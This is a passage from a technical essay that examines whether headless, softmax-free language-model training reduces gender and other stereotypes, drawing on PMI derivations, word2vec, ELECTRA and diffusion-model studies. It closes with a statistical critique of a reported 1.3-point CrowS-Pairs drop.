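The counts also affect how rare tokens move early in training. When all the scores are still equal, a token that fills $n_k$ of the $K$ positions has probability $n_k/K$ everywhere, so the pushes on its vector add up to $n_k$. The pulls from the positions where it is the right answer add up to $n_k$ as well. The token's vector therefore moves in proportion to

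$$n_k\,(\bar h_k - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the average context vector at the token's own positions and $\bar h$ is the average over the whole batch. Anything that all contexts share cancels out, so rare tokens avoid the early drift that ordinary cross-entropy causes.

This supports the claim that headless training treats rare tokens' vectors better. For stereotypes, the more important result is the one about PMI.

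### What happens to a stereotype

Suppose "she" makes up 0.4% of all tokens and "he" 1.2%. In a sentence about a nurse, the next word is "she" 60% of the time and "he" 30%. In the same sentence about an engineer, it is "she" 10% of the time and "he" 60%. The table gives the log of the she-to-he ratio implied by the ideal scores under each loss, so a positive number favours "she".

| Context | P(she) | P(he) | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss |
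|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about gender | 0.004 | 0.012 | −1.10 | 0 |
| After "nurse" | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 | +1.79 |
| After "engineer" | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 | −0.69 |
| Gap between the occupations | | | 2.48 | 2.48 |

A batch with only two candidates shows where the 1.79 comes from. Suppose the candidates after "nurse" are one "she" and one "he", and the model must pick the word that really came next. If "she" is the real word and "he" is a random draw, the probability is proportional to 0.6 × 0.012 = 0.0072. If the roles are reversed, it is proportional to 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012. The first case is six times as likely as the second, and log 6 is 1.79. Because "he" is so common, chance easily explains its presence in the batch.

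The contrastive loss removes the default preference for "he", so "he" and "she" get the same score when the context carries no information about gender. But it does this by adding 1.10 to every row, which leaves the differences between rows unchanged. Under both losses, the odds of "she" over "he" are therefore 12 times as high after "nurse" as after "engineer".

Someone who looked at only one occupation could reach a different conclusion. The contrastive scores favour "she" for the nurse by six to one, up from two to one, which makes that stereotype look stronger. They favour "he" for the engineer by two to one, down from six to one, which makes that stereotype look weaker. Both changes come from how often the two pronouns occur overall, and the model has learned nothing different about either job.

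A method called logit adjustment can produce the same scores without headless training. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) reviews this method, which subtracts the log of each category's frequency from the scores of a classifier already trained with cross-entropy. Applying it to an ordinary language model would give the right-hand column of the table and leave the gap of 2.48 unchanged.

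The result counts against the hope that a headless model stereotypes less. Yahia and colleagues also used PMI to measure stereotypical associations in training text, although they counted pairs of words within a fixed distance and the formula here uses the whole context. Headless training explicitly trains the model to learn the same associations that, on the text-based view, cause stereotypes.

### Where real models may differ

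All of this assumes an ideal model with unlimited text and capacity, trained against randomly drawn wrong candidates. A headless model's wrong candidates instead come from the same batch of texts as the right one. With eight sequences in a batch, an eighth of the candidates come from the sequence the model is reading. Words typical of that text therefore appear as wrong candidates more often than they would in a random draw from all the text, and the correction lowers their scores further.

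This could weaken a stereotype. Suppose that in articles about nurses, 2% of all tokens are "she" and 0.4% are "he", while in articles about engineers 0.2% are "she" and 2% are "he". If one article fills each sequence, the share of "she" among the candidates in the nurse's case is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(0.02) + \tfrac{7}{8}(0.004) = 0.006,$$

up from 0.004. Doing the same for the other three cases changes the two log ratios to +1.30 and −0.55, so the gap between the occupations falls from 2.48 to 1.85. With 32 sequences in the batch, it would fall only to 2.31.

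Evidence from speech suggests that the source of the wrong candidates affects what a model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model to pick out the next fragment of a recording, then tested how well its vectors could identify speech sounds. Accuracy was 65.2% when the wrong candidates came from the same recording and 57.3% when they came only from other recordings by various speakers. In the second case, the model could probably find the right fragment by recognising the voice, without learning as much about the sounds.

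Godey and colleagues make a related argument for text. They expect a loss that mostly separates words occurring together to give better feedback, because separating those words is more linguistically relevant than separating every word from every other. They do not connect this argument to stereotypes. It seems a more promising reason to expect less stereotyping than the argument about rare tokens, because it would also apply to common words like "she". But the size of the effect in the example depends on made-up frequencies, and most articles are probably too short to fill a sequence of 2,048 tokens.

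Small batches also add noise. According to the proofs, the *best* scores are the same with few wrong candidates as with many, but with few, a model trained on limited text may end up further from them. Ma and Collins showed that their method approaches the full softmax's data efficiency only as the number of wrong candidates grows. In a test with very small left-to-right models, Godey and colleagues found that larger batches helped, and only the largest, with 128 sequences, produced a headless model that clearly beat its conventional counterpart. This noise probably affects rare tokens most. A token that occurs once in a million positions appears in only about one in 830 batches of 1,200 positions, so its vector is learned from very few examples under either loss.

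Limited capacity is a weaker reason to expect a difference. A model's scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Godey and Artzi explain that the number of independent directions in this table cannot exceed the number of entries in the context vector, which is far smaller than the vocabulary. A model therefore can't match every probability exactly. But moving from log-probabilities to PMI subtracts a fixed number from each column, which changes the number of independent directions by at most one. The headless target is therefore about as hard to represent as the ordinary one. The two losses could still lead to different approximations, but there is no algebraic reason to expect the headless one to be less stereotyped.

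### The synonym test

Godey and colleagues ran one test of how headless training changes the embeddings. They reasoned that "sofa" and "couch" fit the same contexts, yet in a tied model trained with cross-entropy, every occurrence of one pushes the other away. In a headless model, this happens only if both are in the batch. They measured the cosine similarity between the input embeddings of synonym pairs from WordNet, a dictionary database. On average, synonyms were 1.4 points more similar in the headless masked model than in the conventional one, and the difference was about 7 points for the left-to-right models.

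The derivation above gives another reason to expect this. If "sofa" is twice as common as "couch" but they appear in the same contexts, an ordinary model must score "sofa" higher by 0.69 in every context, so the two output vectors have to differ. Their PMI with each context is the same, so a headless model can give them identical vectors.

The authors write that they "do not observe a radical difference" between the two kinds of model, and suggest comparing the vectors that the models compute for words in context. The test is also hard to interpret because they do not report similarities for random pairs of words, so the headless embeddings may be more similar to one another in general. Another problem is that if the conventional left-to-right model kept Pythia's untied embeddings, the argument about pushes does not apply to it. In that case, its input embeddings may have stayed closer to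 their random starting values, which would also make synonyms look less similar. This could explain why the difference was so much larger for the left-to-right models.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about bias, because a model that recognises synonyms more easily could apply what it learns from text about "physicians" to "doctors" too, possibly including stereotypes.

### Putting an output layer back

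A headless left-to-right model generates poor text when its input embeddings are used as an output layer, even though training taught it to match them, because the scores leave out word frequency. Suppose "the" has a 5% chance of coming next in some context, the same as its overall frequency, while a rare word has a chance of 1 in 100,000, ten times its usual rate. Their PMI values are 0 and 2.3, so a softmax over these scores would make the rare word ten times as likely as "the", when it should be 5,000 times less likely.

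The LAMBADA results fit this explanation. With its input embeddings as the output layer, the headless model had a much higher perplexity than the conventional model (524 against 170) but only slightly lower accuracy (18.3% against 19.5%). The last word of a LAMBADA passage depends heavily on the context, so ranking words by PMI often puts the right word first even when the probabilities are badly wrong.

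In theory, adding each token's log frequency to its score would repair the probabilities without any training. Godey and colleagues chose to train the model further:

1. They added an output layer and set its starting values to the input embeddings.
2. They trained this layer and the rest of the model together, using ordinary next-token prediction with cross-entropy.
3. They continued for 10,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. The original headless training had 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each, so this stage used about 1.7% as much text.

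Perplexity on LAMBADA fell to 153.5, better than the conventional model's. The released model's Hugging Face page describes it as "briefly fine-tuned for language generation".

Although comparatively brief, this stage covers about 5.2 billion tokens, at 2,048 tokens per sequence. In tests by Yahia and colleagues, Pythia 1B's preferences started to follow its training text after about 4.2 billion tokens. The extra training could therefore teach a model a good deal about stereotypes even if the headless stage had taught it nothing. It is hard to judge how much it affected this particular model, partly because the paper gives the learning rate as $10^{-4}$ in one place and $10^{-5}$ in another.

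The extra training also reverses the change in how the model scores common words. It uses ordinary cross-entropy, for which the ideal score is $\log P(k \mid c)$ plus a term that depends only on the context, so the output layer has to learn the preference for common words that headless training leaves out. The headless model in the CrowS-Pairs comparison had already received this extra training. If both models had learned their final objective perfectly from the same text, they would assign the same probabilities to every sentence and get the same stereotype score. Any real difference between them must come from what each had failed to learn, or from effects of the headless stage that 10,000 steps of cross-entropy did not remove.

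## Stereotypes in models trained with other objectives

Some models that never had a softmax output layer still show stereotypes, which is evidence against the layer being their main source. GloVe has human-like associations, and word2vec's vectors contain plenty of gender stereotypes. Word2vec is the closer parallel to headless training, because the scores that minimize its usual loss also measure PMI. The evidence on newer objectives is thinner, mostly because the models that researchers have compared differ in more than their loss.

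### How word2vec avoids the softmax

Word2vec learns fixed vectors for each word from the words that appear near it. In its skip-gram version, the model takes a word and tries to predict its neighbours. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, considered a full softmax impractical for this, because the cost of each prediction grows with the vocabulary, which can have 100,000 to 10 million words. They used negative sampling instead. The model sees one real pair of neighbours, such as "nurse" and "hospital", along with $k$ fake pairs that combine "nurse" with randomly drawn words, and it learns to tell the real pair from the fake ones. The loss is

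$$L = -\log\sigma(w\cdot c) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_i), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $w$ is the vector of the first word, $c$ is the vector of its real neighbour and the $c_i$ are the vectors of the random words. (Each word has two vectors, one for each role.) The function $\sigma$ turns a score into the probability that a pair is real. Every pair gets its own probability, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one over the vocabulary. For large datasets, Mikolov and colleagues found that two to five fake pairs could be enough.

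Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores this loss favours. Suppose two words occur together $n_{wc}$ times, the words themselves occur $n_w$ and $n_c$ times, and the text contains $N$ pairs in total. The random draws will produce the same pair about $k\,n_w n_c/N$ times. The best value of $\sigma(w \cdot c)$ is the share of these appearances that are real, which means that $e^{w\cdot c}$ should equal the number of real appearances divided by the number of fake ones. Taking logs,

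$$w\cdot c = \log\frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w\,n_c} - \log k = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

Since $\log k$ is the same for every pair, an ideal skip-gram model learns PMI, much as an ideal headless model does. This result assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair exactly. Real vectors don't, and the loss then puts more weight on fitting common pairs.

Word2vec also keeps a little of the preference for common words. Mikolov and colleagues got better vectors when they drew the random words in proportion to frequency raised to the power of 3/4. This leaves a quarter of the neighbour's log frequency in the ideal score. If "he" is three times as common as "she", frequency alone raises its score by 0.27 relative to "she", compared with 1.10 under cross-entropy and zero under an ideal headless loss.

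### Gender stereotypes in word2vec

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. These vectors came from a variant that predicts a word from its neighbours, so Levy and Goldberg's result for skip-gram doesn't apply to them exactly, but they were trained with negative sampling. Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, a documentation page for the vectors, quotes Mikolov saying that training used about 100 billion words and three negative examples for each real one.

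Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by how far their vectors pointed in the direction from "he" to "she". The three at the female end were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and the three at the male end were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. They also correlated at 0.81 with positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so a different loss and different text gave a similar ranking.

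The researchers then searched for pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten crowdworkers about each of 150 pairs. At least half the workers judged 72 pairs to be appropriate analogies, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 to reflect a gender stereotype, such as "sewing" and "carpentry".

The vectors reflect the wider contexts in which words appear, and those contexts can carry a stereotype that counting adjacent words would miss. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because people tend to leave out what they take for granted. The vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female" than to "male".

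Word2vec can also exaggerate gender associations in its training text. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared the gender associations of skip-gram vectors with those expected from the training text. Most words were, on average, no more gendered in the vectors than in the text. But training amplified the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse" and for words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition. This weakens one argument for blaming softmax, since a model can amplify stereotypes without it.

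None of this shows whether a full softmax would have made the vectors more stereotyped. The best test would train two sets of vectors on the same text, one with each loss. Mikolov and colleagues did something fairly close to this. They trained skip-gram vectors on the same billion words of news with negative sampling and with hierarchical softmax, which calculates a word's probability through a series of two-way choices. But they compared the methods on speed and on analogies such as countries and their capitals, and did not measure gender bias.

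### Frequency effects without a softmax

Word frequency also affects vectors trained without a full softmax. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText vectors on English Wikipedia, then on a copy with all the words in random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so no two words should end up more similar than any others. But similarity still depended on frequency under all three methods, and the most common words were especially similar to one another. The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

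An ideal skip-gram model would not produce this frequency pattern, because in shuffled text every pair of words has a PMI of about zero. The best score for a pair therefore doesn't depend on the first word, and every word could have the same vector. The pattern must come from real training falling short of the ideal. The headless derivation also describes ideal scores, so a loss that removes frequency from the best possible scores may still leave plenty of it in the vectors that a real model learns.

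Valentini and colleagues next tested how frequency affects measured bias. They scored each word by its cosine similarity with "she" minus its similarity with "he". Then they randomly deleted sentences containing "he", reducing the word's count from about 12 million to as few as 10,000, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion shouldn't change the kinds of context "he" appears in, so the remaining text should be about as stereotyped as before.

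The scores still changed considerably. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" could go from scoring as male to scoring as female, even more so than "hostess". With FastText, words of every frequency shifted towards female as "he" became rarer. Skip-gram was the least affected, and only very common words shifted clearly. Scores comparing "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar effects.

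The related study by Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, used longer lists of gendered words and left their frequencies alone. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. Both skip-gram and GloVe vectors made common words look male on average, and they still did so after shuffling, when no word had any real association with either gender. For comparison, the researchers also calculated bias directly from the text, without training any vectors:

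$$\text{Bias}(x) = \text{PMI}(x,A) - \text{PMI}(x,B) = \log\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)},$$

where $A$ is the list of female words and $B$ the list of male ones. This measure leaned slightly towards male throughout, but showed no clear dependence on the frequency of $x$. So the frequency effect came from the vectors or from comparing them by cosine, since PMI itself was largely free of it.

Cosine similarity probably accounts for some of the bias measured in word embeddings. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a word with no gender association in an ideal skip-gram model has equal cosine similarities with "he" and "she" only if those two words are equally common. Common words have longer vectors, and the cosine divides by length, so equal dot products become unequal cosines. The same problem affects the association test that Caliskan and colleagues used on GloVe, although their word lists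 may have partly offset it.

These studies examine using word vectors to measure bias in text, which Valentini and colleagues explicitly distinguish from measuring bias in a language model. The studies still show that frequency distortion can remain after a full softmax is removed. They don't show how much remains in a headless model, or whether softmax would produce more.

### Replaced-token detection

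Word2vec provides only limited evidence about modern language models, because it is shallow and gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence. BERT, GPT and the headless models are transformers, whose many layers adjust each word's vector to its context. A full softmax might worsen a transformer's stereotypes by affecting those layers in ways that word2vec cannot reproduce.

ELECTRA is a well-known alternative for transformers that trains two models together, as *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* (2021) explains. The generator is an ordinary masked model that fills in blanks using a softmax. The discriminator reads the filled-in text and classifies each token as original or replaced, using a yes-or-no output instead of a softmax over the vocabulary. After training, developers keep only the discriminator.

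The discriminator's task depends on the generator's mistakes. If the generator fills a blank after "The nurse said that" with "she" exactly as often as real writers do, the word "she" gives no clue that a token is a replacement. If the generator chooses "she" too often, the word becomes weak evidence of a replacement. It isn't obvious whether training on this task leads to more or less stereotyping than ordinary prediction, especially in the layers that later tasks use.

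*Evaluation of Social Biases in Recent Large Pre-Trained Models* (Sharma, Anand and colleagues, 2023) tested ELECTRA alongside BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa (a later masked model). In its StereoSet test, each model chooses which of two sentences better follows a given one.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet, follow-up sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| DistilBERT | 56.8% | 57.6% |
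| DeBERTa | 52.6% | 21.7% |
| ELECTRA | 56.8% | 58.3% |

ELECTRA's CrowS-Pairs score is 3.7 points below BERT's, a larger difference than the headless model's 1.3. But DistilBERT scores almost the same as ELECTRA, and DeBERTa scores lower, although both learned to predict masked tokens with a softmax. Differences this large can therefore arise without dropping the softmax. These released models also differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the loss.

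A more basic problem is that CrowS-Pairs requires probabilities for particular words, which ELECTRA's discriminator doesn't produce, and Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they obtained them. If they added an output layer without training it, the scores would be mostly noise. If they used the generator, they tested an ordinary masked language model.

The StereoSet result avoids this problem because Sharma and colleagues gave every model except BERT a new layer, trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. But that layer may have its own effect. DeBERTa scored 21.7%, meaning it strongly preferred sentences that go against stereotypes, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the extra training caused this.

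A better comparison would use the intermediate models in the original paper, *ELECTRA* (2020). One of them was still a generative model, but it predicted every token in the input, including those that hadn't been replaced. It closed most of the gap between BERT and ELECTRA on language tasks, which suggests that much of ELECTRA's advantage comes from learning at every position. Bias scores for that model and for ELECTRA would help show whether the yes-or-no loss affects stereotypes.

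### Sampling methods and vector prediction

Other losses avoid the full softmax in different ways:

- **Noise-contrastive estimation** also trains a model to tell real words from random ones, but it takes into account how likely each random word was to be drawn. Levy and Goldberg show that the ideal score is $\log P(w \mid c) - \log k$, so it learns ordinary conditional probabilities and keeps the preference for common words.
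- **Sampled softmax** compares the right token with a random sample of others. With the correction that Ma and Collins studied, it has the same ideal scores as an ordinary language model.
- **Continuous-output losses** train a model to produce a vector close to a stored embedding of the right word. If those embeddings come from word2vec or a similar method, the targets already contain gender stereotypes.
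- **Latent-prediction losses** train a model to predict another network's internal vectors for a missing piece of text, so the target isn't a word at all. What the model learns about social groups then depends partly on what those vectors contain.

None of the bias studies described so far tested a language model trained with any of these four losses. The first two losses were designed to approximate the usual probabilities, so there is little theoretical reason to expect them to reduce stereotypes. The other two change the target more deeply, and their effect is harder to predict.

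### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right as GPT does. The best-known open ones, LLaDA and Dream, still use a softmax to give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each blank, and their training loss is a form of cross-entropy based on the log-probability of the right token. Because they change what the model predicts from but keep the softmax, they can be used to test whether another objective reduces stereotypes, but not whether removing the softmax does.

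Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested LLaDA, its successor LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on Open-BBQ, a version of BBQ in which models write out their reasoning before answering. All three models tended to choose the stereotyped person when the question didn't contain enough information to answer it, and showed little bias when it did. In LLaDA, stereotyped answers outnumbered anti-stereotyped ones by 46.5% of all answers to questions about age, but by only 2.9% for race.

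Left-to-right models show a similar overall pattern, which Saito and colleagues take as a sign that diffusion models also inherit bias from their training text. Their main comparison didn't include a left-to-right model trained on the same data, so it can't show which objective produces more bias. The scores also varied by more than 40% depending on the settings used to fill in blanks, enough to change which model looked most biased.

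Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, separated the models' own probabilities from the effects of those settings. They asked the models for short stories about people in 60 occupations and measured the probability of a female main character before the model had filled in any words. Across occupations, these probabilities correlated with women's share of the jobs in the United States, at 0.80 for LLaDA and 0.76 for Dream, so both models had learned the usual link between gender and occupation. Dream's result is weaker evidence about its training objective because its developers started from a fully trained left-to-right model.

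LLaDA's default method for filling in blanks then strengthened the pattern. At each step it draws a word for every blank, but keeps only the words with the highest probabilities and redraws the rest. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a "she" is more likely to be redrawn. Che and colleagues estimate that this could reduce a 40% option to about 22%. LLaDA also fills in its highest-probability words first, and these tended to make a male character more likely. In one prompt about a manager, the model gave a 66% probability to a woman, but only 21% of the finished stories had one.

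This kind of amplification happens after training, with the model's weights fixed. Researchers who compared finished text from a diffusion model and a left-to-right model could easily mistake it for an effect of the training loss. Che and colleagues included the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B as a reference, but its training wasn't matched to that of LLaDA or Dream.

### Losses that name the groups

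Some losses target stereotypes directly. Qian and colleagues proposed one in 2019 that adds a penalty when a model gives different probabilities to paired words. For "she" and "he", the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\bigl|\log P(\text{she}\mid c) - \log P(\text{he}\mid c)\bigr|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the penalties would be 0.69 after "nurse" and 1.79 after "engineer". A large enough $\lambda$ would push both towards zero and close the gap between the occupations, which an ideal headless loss leaves unchanged.

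Saito and colleagues tried this penalty on LLaDA, and two others that cover larger groups of words. One penalises the words' shares of probability for differing from equal shares, and the other penalises the variance of their log-probabilities. They combined each penalty with two kinds of further training, one on correct answers and one on the model's own later predictions. Before this training, LLaDA's average bias score was 0.171 on questions that don't give enough information to answer them, where zero means no bias.

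| Added penalty | After training on correct answers | After training on its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| Difference between paired words | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Distance from equal shares | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.001 | 0.054 |

Training on correct answers accounted for most of the improvement in the first column, even without a penalty. The paired-word penalty added little, perhaps because Saito and colleagues applied it only to the two people named in each question. The other penalties, which also used a list of 159 groups of related words, brought the score close to zero. LLaDA's general knowledge and ability to follow instructions did not worsen significantly. However, the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so the model may have partly learned how to answer this kind of question. The experiment also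 changed an already trained model and kept its softmax, so it is weak evidence about pretraining from scratch.

These penalties require someone to list the words the model should treat alike. The headless loss needs no such list, which would be a practical advantage if it reduced stereotyping.

Any list of word pairs has gaps, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, removing the direction between "man" and "woman" from word vectors has the same effect as training on text that treats those two words alike. The guarantee doesn't extend to pairs outside the list, such as "policeman" and "policewoman". Equalising can also erase useful distinctions. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a good language model should assign a much higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation".

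## Whether the reported drop in stereotyping is real

The drop from 57.3% to 56.0% could easily be chance. It amounts to about 22 of 1,677 sentence pairs and comes from one training run per model. Retraining the same model with a different seed often changes the score by more. The headless model had also received some ordinary cross-entropy training before the test. The experiment was too small to detect or rule out a real effect of this size.

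### The experiment

Godey and colleagues used the Pythia-70M architecture for both left-to-right models and trained them on OpenWebText2 with the same settings except for the loss. The headless model then went through the short stage that gave it an output layer. The researchers tested both models on tasks from the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program.

The table shows all six results, with the standard error of each score after the ± sign. The last column is the gap between the models divided by the standard error of that gap, calculated as if the two scores were independent.

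| Test | Conventional | Headless | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 41.9 ± 4.8 | 66.0 ± 3.1 | 4.2 |
| BoolQ | 47.8 ± 0.9 | 53.0 ± 0.9 | 4.1 |
| PubMedQA | 43.8 ± 1.6 | 47.5 ± 1.6 | 1.6 |
| RACE | 23.7 ± 1.3 | 26.0 ± 1.4 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | 66.4 ± 1.5 | 64.5 ± 1.5 | −0.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 56.0 ± 1.2 | 0.8 |

The first five tests measure how often a model answers questions correctly. Godey and colleagues mark the headless model's lead as statistically significant on QASPER, BoolQ and PubMedQA, but not on CrowS-Pairs, where the gap is smallest relative to its error. In the main text, they write only that the headless model "seems slightly less prone to stereotypes". In their ethics statement, they go a little further and write that the result indicates headless training "may mitigate some of the biases" that the benchmark measures.

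The table also omits tasks on which the models differed little compared with the error, so it probably makes the two models look more different than they are.

This is the only bias result in the paper. Godey and colleagues reported no stereotype scores for their English or multilingual masked models, although CrowS-Pairs was designed for masked models.

### How much 22 sentence pairs can show

The standard error of a percentage depends on the number of items. If a model prefers the stereotype in a fraction $p$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error is

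$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.573$ and $n = 1{,}677$, this gives 1.21 percentage points, which matches the reported ±1.2. The 1,508 pairs of the original benchmark would give 1.27, which rounds to 1.3, so the test probably used the revised English version. This error measures only how much the score would vary if the benchmark contained a different set of similar pairs.

The conventional model preferred the stereotype in about 961 pairs and the headless model in about 939. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{1.21^2 + 1.21^2} = 1.71$ points, and the observed difference would be about 0.8 standard errors. Two models with the same tendency to stereotype would then differ by at least this much about 45% of the time.

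The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points more stereotyping in the headless model to almost 5 points less. The result is therefore compatible with no effect or a fairly large one. A drop of about seven points, like the one Yahia and colleagues found on CrowS-Pairs after strict filtering of the training text, is unlikely given this interval.

Treating the scores as independent wastes information, because both models judged the same sentences. Some pairs lead almost any model to choose the stereotype, and these reveal nothing about the difference between the two models. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, uses only the pairs on which the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the conventional model prefers the stereotype, and $c$ the number in which only the headless model does. The test statistic is

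$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

The difference $b-c$ is about 22, but the paper does not report how often the models disagreed. The table shows how the result would change with the number of disagreements.

| Share of pairs on which the models disagree | $b$ | $c$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 73 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 221 | 199 | 1.1 |
| 49% | 422 | 400 | 0.8 |

The last row shows the expected result if the two models' answers were unrelated. The difference would reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 only if the models disagreed on at most about 7.5% of the pairs.

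Separately trained models probably disagree more often than that. The best evidence is from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. It measured agreement between models that differed only in seed on two sets of science questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. The same kappa on CrowS-Pairs would mean that the models disagreed on about 25% of the pairs, which would give a $z$ of about 1.1. Models trained with different losses might agree even less.

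### Variation between training runs

A paired test could at best show that these two models' scores differ. It couldn't show that the training objective caused the difference, because a model's score also depends on its seed, which determines its starting weights and the order of its training text.

Yahia and colleagues measured this variation in ten Pythia-410M models that differed only in seed. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. That standard deviation matches the sampling error in the headless experiment only by coincidence. All ten models were tested on the same sentences, so the choice of sentences cannot explain the differences between them. In 20 of the 45 possible pairs (44%), the scores differ by at least 1.3 points, the size of the headless gap, even though all ten models used the same loss.

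The scores for individual types of bias varied even more. In the race category alone, the number of pairs in which a model preferred the stereotype differed by 34 between the highest and lowest seeds, more than the entire difference of 22 pairs between the headless and conventional models.

The standard deviation also gives a rough idea of how many runs a convincing experiment would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per objective is about

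$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma = 1.21$ and $\delta = 1.3$, this comes to 14 runs. Godey and colleagues report 1,712 GPU hours for the conventional model and 1,052 for the headless one, so 14 runs of each would take about 39,000 GPU hours.

This estimate depends heavily on the standard deviation. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden spikes in training loss and drops in performance in two of the ten Pythia-410M runs. Without these two runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.73. But when Aribandi and colleagues trained five copies each of two sizes of BERT, the copies varied more than the Pythia models did.

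| Models | Standard deviation of CrowS-Pairs score | Runs needed per objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, eight stable runs | 0.73 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M, all ten runs | 1.21 | 14 |
| Larger BERT, five runs | 1.7 | 27 |
| Smaller BERT, five runs | 2.8 | 73 |

The BERT figures are rough because five runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation. The formula also slightly understates the number of runs needed when that number is as small as five. But every estimate is well above the single run per objective in the headless experiment.

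None of the estimates comes from a model that closely matches the one in the headless comparison, which was about a sixth the size of Pythia-410M and trained on different text. The scoring may differ too, since Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length and Godey and colleagues do not give their formula. The two papers' scores do not seem directly comparable, because all ten Pythia-410M models scored below 53% and the larger Pythia 1B scored 55.9%, yet the conventional 70-million-parameter model scored 57.3%. The spread between seeds may also differ.

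The models from van der Wal and colleagues include ten runs of Pythia-70M, which would give a closer estimate, but the researchers tested them only on the gender items in CrowS-Pairs. They found that results on their bias tests varied widely between seeds, and suggest this reflects the tests' "poor reliability", for instance because a benchmark is small or has poor items, rather than real differences in bias.

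The results from Yahia and colleagues fit this explanation. The two Pythia-410M models with the highest CrowS-Pairs scores were both among the four lowest on StereoSet. If some seeds really produced more biased models, those models should tend to score higher on other benchmarks too.

The score can also change within a single training run by more than the difference between the headless and conventional models. Pythia 1B's score rose from 54.1% to 55.9% over the last 6,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

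Aribandi and colleagues found that their BERT models did about equally well on ordinary language tasks, despite their different stereotype scores. For example, the smaller models' accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Checking ordinary performance alone would therefore not reveal that the bias score might change with another seed. Aribandi and colleagues advise against generalising from one such result to a whole training setup. On that advice, the 56.0% result, which comes from one headless model, is weak evidence about headless training in general.

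### The effect of restoring the output layer

Even if the difference were real, it would be unclear whether headless training caused it, because the tested model had also trained with cross-entropy on about 5.2 billion tokens while learning to use its new output layer.

In the tests by Yahia and colleagues, Pythia 1B scored 43.6% before training, 49.9% after 4.2 billion tokens, 49.8% after 6.3 billion and 55.9% at the end. About half of the rise therefore happened within as much text as the headless model saw in this stage. Pythia 1B started from random weights, whereas the headless model already had well-trained inner layers and may have needed less text to learn the same associations.

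If the headless stage produced a less stereotyped model, the later cross-entropy stage may have brought some of the stereotypes back. The true effect of the headless loss would then be larger than 1.3 points.

The extra training may also have distorted the comparison by not fully restoring the headless model's preference for common words. Words for disadvantaged groups are often rarer than their counterparts, as "she" is rarer than "he", and a model with too weak a preference for common words would give the rarer words too much probability. Most of the stereotypical sentences in CrowS-Pairs are about the disadvantaged group, so this would probably raise the headless model's stereotype score. That makes it a poor explanation for the drop, though it could have hidden a larger one.

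The two models also finished training under different conditions. The conventional model's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell gradually. In the headless model's last stage, which added 10,000 steps, the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 and then stayed constant. Godey and colleagues did not give a conventional model the same extra stage, which would have shown whether the stage by itself affects the CrowS-Pairs score. They also did not report the headless model's CrowS-Pairs score from before the stage, although they tested the model on LAMBADA at that point.

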